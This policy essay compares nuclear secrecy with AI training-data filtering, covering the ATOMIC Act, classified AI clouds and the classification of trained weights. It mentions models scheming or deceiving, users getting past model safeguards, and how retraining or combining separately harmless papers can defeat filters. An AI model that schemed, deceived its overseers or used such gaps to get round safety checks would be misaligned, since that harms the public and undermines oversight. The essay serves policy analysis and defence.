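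The proposed ATOMIC Act covers only developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years, according to *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Deseret News (2026) reports that a developer could also qualify by using an enormous amount of computing power, and that the bill defines advanced AI as a system trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. The newspaper lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta as companies that have probably used that much computing power.

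These companies would have to give the national laboratories secure access and technical information. The laboratories would test whether a model produces sensitive nuclear information, whether users can get past its safeguards, and whether it deceives people or behaves unpredictably when the stakes are high. They would also work on ways to contain and reduce the risks. The Energy Department would report to Congress within a year and then annually, and the program would last seven years.

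Deseret News lists five things that the bill counts as an "AI nuclear incident":

- a model generates information or help that would likely serve someone who is unlawfully developing, acquiring or using a nuclear weapon or nuclear material;
- a model generates Restricted Data;
- someone loses control of nuclear weapons, material or facilities;
- a foreign terrorist organization or foreign adversary gains unauthorized access to such a system, manipulates it or interferes with it;
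- a model engages in "scheming behavior" relating to nuclear weapons, materials, facilities or stockpiles.

The item on Restricted Data is both too broad and hard to apply. A leak does not declassify a fact, so a model could cause an "incident" by repeating an old newspaper story that helps no one build a weapon. The first item already covers information that would help. Only people with access to the secrets could recognize Restricted Data in an answer. Announcing that they had found some would confirm that the answer was right, as the lawsuit did for Morland's article. The laboratories would have to keep such findings secret, and a company's engineers might need clearances to learn what to fix.

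Jacobs, one of the bill's sponsors, calls its provisions "common-sense guardrails", but Andrew Caprio, an aide to fellow sponsor Maloy, told Deseret News that outside testing is "not putting guardrails" on AI. Caprio's description seems more accurate, because neither the release nor the newspaper mentions a power to block a model that fails testing.

Asked about smaller companies, Caprio said that many train their models on the answers of larger ones, as he said the Chinese company DeepSeek had done, so testing the large models would in effect test the small ones too. This is only partly true, because a developer can copy a model's abilities without its refusals and may add its own training data.

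Maloy introduced the bill on 27 July, and it was then before the House Science, Space and Technology Committee (ExchangeMonitor, *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee*, 2026). Any bill that both chambers have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 must start again, as a newsletter article about other nuclear bills explains (genathekernel, *Fuel, Financing, and Permits*, 2026). A broader bill from 2025 would have had the Energy Department evaluate advanced AI in general (AGORA, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025).

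NNSA would also need permission to spend the money. According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 3117*, Congress has limited the agency's funding for AI research. Outside bodies may use its resources for a lasting national security AI program only if they pay the full cost and do not interfere with its nuclear work.

### Models inside the secret world

The government is also moving AI into places that hold real nuclear secrets. On 30 June 2026 NNSA (2026) announced a cloud system, built with Amazon Web Services, for information that is both Secret and Restricted Data. It was the first cloud authorized for such data across the whole nuclear weapons enterprise. It connects laboratories, factories and other sites for engineering, simulation and data analysis, and it will run NNSA's first projects under the Genesis Mission, a national program to use AI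 in science. NNSA says design and production sites can share tools while keeping boundaries between them. Easier sharing may prevent delays like those that compartmentalization caused in the Manhattan Project, but an intruder or disloyal employee who got past the boundaries could reach more information.

Other agencies are doing the same. Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, describes another cloud housed in data centers accredited for highly classified work. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that the Pentagon was replacing Anthropic's models in classified work and had begun to deploy advanced models tuned for military use.

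A model can read secret documents when a user asks a question, a method called retrieval that doesn't change the model's weights. The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?* quotes a software executive who says retrieval lets analysts see only what their jobs require, which preserves the need-to-know rule. A model can also learn from secret documents during training, which changes its weights.

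Until recently, the Pentagon let AI models read classified data but not train on it. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that officials were discussing training copies of companies' models in secure data centers on material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with clearances. Officials planned to train on unclassified data first, such as commercial satellite images, to see how well the models performed.

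Aalok Mehta, who directs the Wadhwani AI Center in Washington, warned that such a model might reveal a secret, such as an agent's name, to military users who are not cleared for it, according to the Greek news site myportal.gr's *Πεντάγωνο*. A retrieval system can check a reader's permissions before it opens a file, but training mixes thousands of files into the same weights, which leaves no separate file to withhold. The safest rule would be to limit the model to people cleared for all of its training data. Few people would qualify, so the model would be of little use to an ordinary analyst.

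### The status of the weights

The weights of a model trained on classified information would almost certainly be classified. The presidential order's rule on carrying over markings also applies to classified information generated "in new form", and weights fitted to classified reports match that description reasonably well. A document drawn from several sources takes the highest classification level among them. One Top Secret report in the training data could therefore make all the weights Top Secret, even if the model had learned nothing usable from that report.

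If the training data included Restricted Data, the weights would probably be Restricted Data too, which has no automatic declassification date. Most battlefield reports fall under the ordinary classification system, but military files also contain Formerly Restricted Data, such as the storage locations of nuclear weapons, and that isn't automatically declassified either.

Declassifying the weights would be much harder than classifying them. A reviewer can black out the secret sentence in a report and release the rest, but nobody can read a file of weights and find the secret. Testers could question the model for months without proving that no other question would reveal it. The deletable groups of neurons that Anthropic tested with AE Studio might help if they could also hold what a model learned from secret reports. Otherwise officials would have to keep the whole file secret or destroy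 it.

The Pentagon's ownership of the data also doesn't settle who would own the weights of a model trained on it. The copy is the company's product at first, but the company may not take it back after training. The company's cleared staff could still remember which training methods worked, and officials would have to decide whether those lessons were also secret.

Every document such a model wrote would also need a marking. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reports that in October 2026 the Pentagon began a trial of using AI to help manage classification. A Pentagon memo blamed outdated procedures for "dysfunction". Software could read faster than the Energy Department's hurried reviewers of the 1970s, but if it made mistakes as often as they did, 10,000 to 30,000 of every million documents it released would still contain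 secrets.

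## Where the nuclear comparison holds and where it fails

Nuclear secrecy limits what people may learn and tell one another, whereas data filtering limits what a model learns and leaves people free to read the same documents. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for governing AI. Hatz argues that the comparison can help even where the fields differ, because it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI.

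### What is still difficult after a leak

A government that obtains a fission bomb design still needs fissile material, which takes years to produce and which inspectors can measure and guard. Design secrecy can therefore fail fairly often without disaster. Biology has no single material of this kind. Turning a description of a pathogen into a weapon still takes laboratory skill, but inspectors cannot measure skill as they can plutonium. Someone who has the finished code for a software attack needs little more than a target that has not fixed the flaw.

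Keeping information out of a model should therefore matter least for nuclear weapons and most for software. But software is also a hard subject to filter, because programmers need to know about many of the flaws that attackers exploit.

AI does have a scarce material of its own, the specialized chips that developers need in huge numbers to train an advanced model. Hatz describes work by Sastry and colleagues, who argue that governments can control chips more easily than data or algorithms because chips are physical objects from a few suppliers. They also see limits to the comparison, because chips are not radioactive and so are harder to detect than uranium, and because nothing in the nuclear field corresponds to the release of trained weights. Unlike plutonium, weights can be copied, and anyone who downloads them gets the product of all those chips and needs far fewer to run the model.

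### Secrets held by a few and papers open to all

The Manhattan Project produced many of its secrets in its own plants and laboratories, so at first few people knew them. A filter for a language model's training data usually starts with text that anyone can find on the web. An attacker can read the same text, which is the best argument against filtering, but many people who could find it could not understand it without help. Training a model without this literature may therefore hinder a beginner a great deal, though it hinders a specialist little.

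The data controls that Bloomfield and colleagues propose for biology are closer to traditional secrecy, because they would cover only newly created data, before most AI developers can get it. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that such data is a good point of control because producing it takes money and expertise, while computing power and code are widely available. Developers who trained a model on the most hazardous data could not take its weights out of the secure computer system. Weights trained on classified documents would probably be treated similarly.

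The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) describes access to data as a continuum from public to highly classified, with several options in between. The proposal uses those middle options, as the Atomic Energy Commission did when it issued access permits to companies in the 1950s.

### Does a model do what Morland did?

Howard Morland spent six months gathering facts about the hydrogen bomb and fitting them together. A language model has done much of the gathering before anyone asks it a question. Fast Company's *How large language models can reconstruct forbidden knowledge* claims that models can do what the Princeton student John Aristotle Phillips did, faster and on a larger scale. That is fair for the gathering, the part of Phillips's work that alarmed Freeman Dyson, but it is less clear how well models can fit the facts together.

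Language models can piece together information that no single training document states, in simple cases. In *Connecting the Dots*, a model fine-tuned only on the results of single coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased, and one fine-tuned on pairs of numbers could write down the function that connected them. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) came a little closer to Morland's task. Researchers trained models on facts about invented chatbots, then tested whether the models could infer from those facts which chatbot had produced sample answers. GPT-4o could do this for some behaviors, but the smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of it. If the ability grows with general capability, today's leading models, which are far more capable than GPT-4o, probably have more of it.

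Morland also had to decide which published statements about the bomb were true, and Judge Warren thought this took skill. The experiments provide little evidence about that skill, because they used simple facts with clear answers. A model may produce a fluent account that mixes true and false statements, and a user without training could not tell them apart.

A model that appears to have deduced a filtered fact may instead have learned it from a passage that the filter missed. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* notes that early language models sometimes seemed to have knowledge that was missing from their training data, and that unwanted passages often appear inside otherwise harmless documents.

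### Four harmless papers

Suppose four published papers each report one fact about an industrial material: how it behaves under stress, how to shape it, how to find tiny flaws in it, and what properties it needs for use in a certain machine. Manufacturers use all four. Only someone who combines them can see how to make a part for a weapon.

| Situation | Nuclear secrecy rules | Data filtering |
|---|---|---|
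| Each paper by itself | Stays open | Probably stays in the training data |
| A review article that joins all four | Officials may classify it | The filter may remove it |
| A person who joins them privately | The government is unlikely to find out | No effect |
| A model that joins them for a user | The developer may be liable, but no court has decided | The filter has already let the papers through |

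Quist's chapter on compilations, hosted by FAS, distinguishes two ways in which open facts can become secret together under American rules. In an association, separately open facts reveal a secret when someone connects them. FAS's *Classification of Associations of Information* notes that this often happens with hardware and materials, where an ordinary item becomes revealing because it goes into a secret device. In a compilation, as Quist uses the word, the danger comes from collecting many open facts in one place.

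The Code of Federal Regulations' *Classification by association or compilation*, a version of the Energy Department's rule, lets officials classify a document on either ground. Under this rule, a compilation may deserve classification because of "added value such as completeness or comprehensiveness". The rule for ordinary defense secrets is stricter. In NASA's version, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Compilation* (2013), the joined facts must reveal an association or relationship that the separate facts do not. The review of the four papers would meet the stricter test because it reveals how to make the part. A bibliography of the papers might not, though the Energy Department's wording could cover it.

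Under either rule, officials would classify the review but leave the papers in libraries, where another reader could repeat the work. A study hosted by FAS objects to this approach, arguing that if a compilation really reveals a secret, officials should have classified some or all of the individual facts, preferably when they first wrote the guide. This makes sense for facts that have never left the government. It comes too late for the four papers, and classifying their facts earlier would have denied manufacturers information they needed.

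The problem was growing before language models existed. FAS reported that the US Navy had told its classifiers to consider compilations when updating their guides, because its networks carried and stored so much data.

A typical filter has a similar weakness. The one O'Brien and colleagues built checks each document separately. It would probably remove a review that described the weapon part, but the four papers could easily pass because it never compares documents. If the filter removed 10 percent of papers like these at random, it would have about a one in three chance of removing at least one of the four. But the remaining information would be incomplete only if no other document contained the missing fact.

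Searching for dangerous sets is hardly practical, because even 1,000 papers contain about 41 billion sets of four. Someone would already have to know which facts belong together. The developer could then remove the fact that manufacturers need least, but would have to remove every copy of it.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can also check the model's answers, which is the equivalent of classifying the review. Checking works best when a user pastes in all four papers and asks what they mean together, because the company can see the request. *Out-of-Context Abduction* points out that inferences a model draws from facts learned in training are much harder to detect.

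### Who may see the list?

Officials keep classification guides secret because the guides reveal something about the secrets they protect. A filter's blocklist reveals less if most of its terms are ordinary. O'Brien and colleagues give "pathogen" as an example of a blocked term, and an attacker would learn nothing from it. The trained classifier is more sensitive because anyone who has it can run it on a large library and keep the documents it flags instead of discarding them. A list of dangerous combinations, such as the four papers, would be even more sensitive.

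Researchers have already begun to decide for themselves what to withhold. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtering code but not the documents it had removed. Maiwald and colleagues, who showed how cheaply a filtered protein model can be retrained, acknowledged that this finding could help someone cause harm. They published it because they thought people should know that other safeguards were necessary, but they withheld their models, their fine-tuning code and the filtered data, although all the data came from public sources. Szilard wanted similar restraint from physicists in 1939, but he wanted them to withhold their findings as well.

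Secrecy also makes filters hard to check. AI companies publish so few details that outsiders cannot tell whether a filter works or whether it also removes legitimate material, such as virology textbooks. Bloomfield and colleagues want clear public rules that would eventually specify which virus families, and what types and amounts of data, fall under each level of control. Scientists could then follow the rules without guessing, but attackers could also learn from them which data the government considers most dangerous.

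A language model's developer could reasonably compromise by publishing the subjects its filter covers and the filter's measured error rates, while showing the classifier and the removed documents only to approved auditors. This would be more than the Atomic Energy Commission offered authors without clearances in 1950.

### The cost of mistakes

Officials can expect blame for releasing a secret by mistake, but rarely for withholding a harmless document. Over-classification is common enough that Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act, which took effect in 2010.

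AI companies have a better reason to avoid withholding too much, because customers may prefer a competitor's model if it can answer more of their questions. This pressure works only when the loss is noticeable. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text could affect a model in ways that standard tests do not measure, so a company may never learn that its model has become worse at, for example, a small branch of veterinary medicine.

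When a filter removes a harmless document from the training data, the document is still in the library, and a user can give it to the model. A historian who asks for a wrongly classified file has no such alternative. Each filtering mistake therefore does much less harm, although a filter can make hundreds of thousands of them in an afternoon. The historian, however, knows that the file exists and can appeal, while the author of a filtered paper is unlikely to learn that it was removed.

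Neither nuclear secrecy nor AI data filtering can avoid a tradeoff between safety and usefulness. *Beyond Data Filtering* calls it inevitable that developers either leave some dangerous content in the training data or remove useful data, partly because the same concepts serve harmful and beneficial purposes. Officials who released the chemistry of reactor fuel in the 1950s could at least rely on inspections afterward, but a developer who leaves dual-use biology in an open-weight model can't rely on them.

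### What can be taken back

Officials who withhold a secret can still release it later, but they cannot take it back once it is public. Similarly, a developer can later teach a filtered model the subject that was left out, but cannot recall an open-weight model that learned dangerous information.

An attacker can also teach a filtered model the material it was filtered to exclude, which has no good parallel in nuclear secrecy. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models for about 17 hours on two processors, and the models remained substantially resistant. In contrast, Glarou and Jaggi found that their largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical research papers, roughly the length of a short book, to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one. Both results can be right, because Glarou and Jaggi used a much smaller model and measured how well it predicted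 medical text, not how well it answered specialist questions.

People disagree about how much a government can do after a dangerous open-weight model is released. Tech Policy Press published an argument that the United States could make such a model hard to get by banning it, because the ban would apply to the websites that distribute models and the cloud companies that run them, and ordinary businesses would then avoid the model. The article includes the caveat that American law cannot easily reach companies and users abroad. A ban would work best against very large models that few people can run without a cloud service, and it would do little about copies already on private computers.

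Hosted models are easier to withdraw. In a July 2026 column, the law firm Paul, Weiss noted that Anthropic's Mythos models had disappeared from public access after news reports that people had found a way around some of their safeguards. The firm warned that acting after release will not always succeed, particularly with open models. Zhang and Henderson make a similar point about nuclear information in open weights.

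### Statutes and voluntary choices

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 applies to everyone in the United States, and serious offenders can be sentenced to life in prison. According to D'Agostino (2021), Restricted Data was based on the idea that the bomb posed such a singular threat that its secrets needed a special legal construction. Training-data filtering usually covers several threats, and each overlaps with a science that many more people practice. An equally broad law covering biology or computer security would therefore affect far more people.

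Prosecutors may also have to reveal secrets in court to punish someone for revealing them. According to Quist's chapter on the effects of classification, hosted by FAS, the government declassified some Restricted Data for the 1951 spying trial of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, and more for another trial in 1964. A company that filters its own data can act the same day and doesn't have to prove anything in court.

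But a company cannot make its competitors do the same. In 1939 a single laboratory in Paris ended Szilard's pact. One developer that releases an equally capable open-weight model without a filter can similarly undo much of the others' work, since an attacker will choose that model. Filtering protects the public only to the extent that the best filtered models are better than the best unfiltered ones an attacker can get.

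American policy in 2026 did little to solve this. The Paul, Weiss column found no overarching federal rules for AI, only executive orders and export control directives. Filtering matters most for open-weight models, but according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*, the administration finished a voluntary, unpublished review framework that reportedly leaves them out.

Bloomfield and colleagues think voluntary rules are too weak for hazardous biological data. They point out that American rules on genetic engineering bind institutions that accept federal research grants but do not cover much private research. They want Congress to pass rules that cover everyone. They expect the system to work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules.

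### How long a restriction has to last

As with nuclear secrets, a restriction on what models learn is worthwhile only if it lasts long enough for someone to use the time. Keeping information about a serious software flaw out of models for six months is very useful if companies need three months to fix it, but the same delay helps only a little if the world is waiting for a new vaccine that takes three years.

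O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models are usually six to twelve months behind the best closed ones. If so, a company that filters a hosted model may gain less than a year before an open model with similar abilities appears, unless that model's developer filters too. Filtering is cheap, so it could still be worthwhile if the model loses little useful knowledge.

Ending a restriction should also be easier with AI. A developer can drop a filter when it trains its next model, while declassifying nuclear information requires an official decision on each fact and a review of each old document. But secrecy tends to outlast the reasons for it. Hoke reported in *Secret Science In Cold War's Aftermath* that scientists complained the government was still classifying at peak levels after the Cold War. AI companies may likewise keep an old filter because nobody remembers to question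 it. Regular review, which Bloomfield and colleagues recommend for their data levels, would help prevent this.

### What writers recommend

People who study early nuclear secrecy disagree about its lessons for AI. According to Hatz, Grace found that Szilard's campaign had limited or ambiguous success at best, although it probably contributed to later censorship and made physicists more aware of how others might use their work. Ord is more skeptical because Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security. He argues that AI developers should not leave safety research until just before they build very powerful systems, because even with strict secrecy, rivals would be close behind and there would be little time for it. Zaidi and Dafoe add that secrecy can damage an organization's decision-making and the trust that cooperation requires.

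Situational Awareness, a series of essays on advanced AI, draws the opposite lesson from the same period. It recounts how Szilard and his friends urged Niels Bohr to keep fission results from the Nazis, and how Bohr insisted that secrecy must never enter physics. It argues that AI companies must protect their research secrets and weights from foreign governments, especially China's. Ord's evidence does not refute this argument, because imperfect security can still slow a thief, but it does suggest that no one should count on a long lead.

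These writers mostly want to protect knowledge of how to build AI, whereas filtering keeps certain knowledge out of a model's training data. The nuclear precedent fits the protection of AI research better, because a company's research methods start out as secrets known to a few employees. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) recommends studying the Manhattan Project's security, the born secret doctrine and the law on secret inventions to learn how to protect such methods.

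Mark and Scher would combine secrecy for dangerous AI research with government approval of models before release. Their precedents for the approval system are the agencies that license aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors. A reactor license depends on whether the reactor is safe, and the public may know how it works. Licensing may be a better nuclear precedent for AI than classification, since an agency can test a model without keeping its subject matter secret.

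Bloomfield and colleagues also try to avoid some of the faults of earlier controls. They recommend an independent Pathogen Data Board with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. Scientists would make a first classification before collecting any data, reviewers would have to answer by a fixed deadline, and an independent body would hear appeals. They stress the deadline because committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to decide. These are sensible protections, and an author who received a letter from the Atomic Energy Commission in 1950 had few of them. They will work only if the board can write rules clear enough for scientists to apply, which Bloomfield and colleagues admit will take much more research.

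Zhang and Henderson want government tests to cover both open-weight models that may contain nuclear information and AI systems that could reconstruct nuclear secrets by doing research with tools. Filtering offers little protection against a capable research system, because the system can look up information that was filtered out of its training data. This is a strong reason to take seriously their closing suggestion that governments should perhaps do less to restrict information and more to intervene downstream of it.

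Nuclear weapons already have downstream controls, such as guarded material, inspections and export controls, that do not depend on what information a chatbot contains. Biology has fewer, though Bloomfield and colleagues mention screening sensitive orders for custom-made genes. The main downstream measure against software attacks is fixing flaws before attackers use them, so controlling what information models contain, and who can use the most capable ones, matters more for software attacks than for nuclear weapons.
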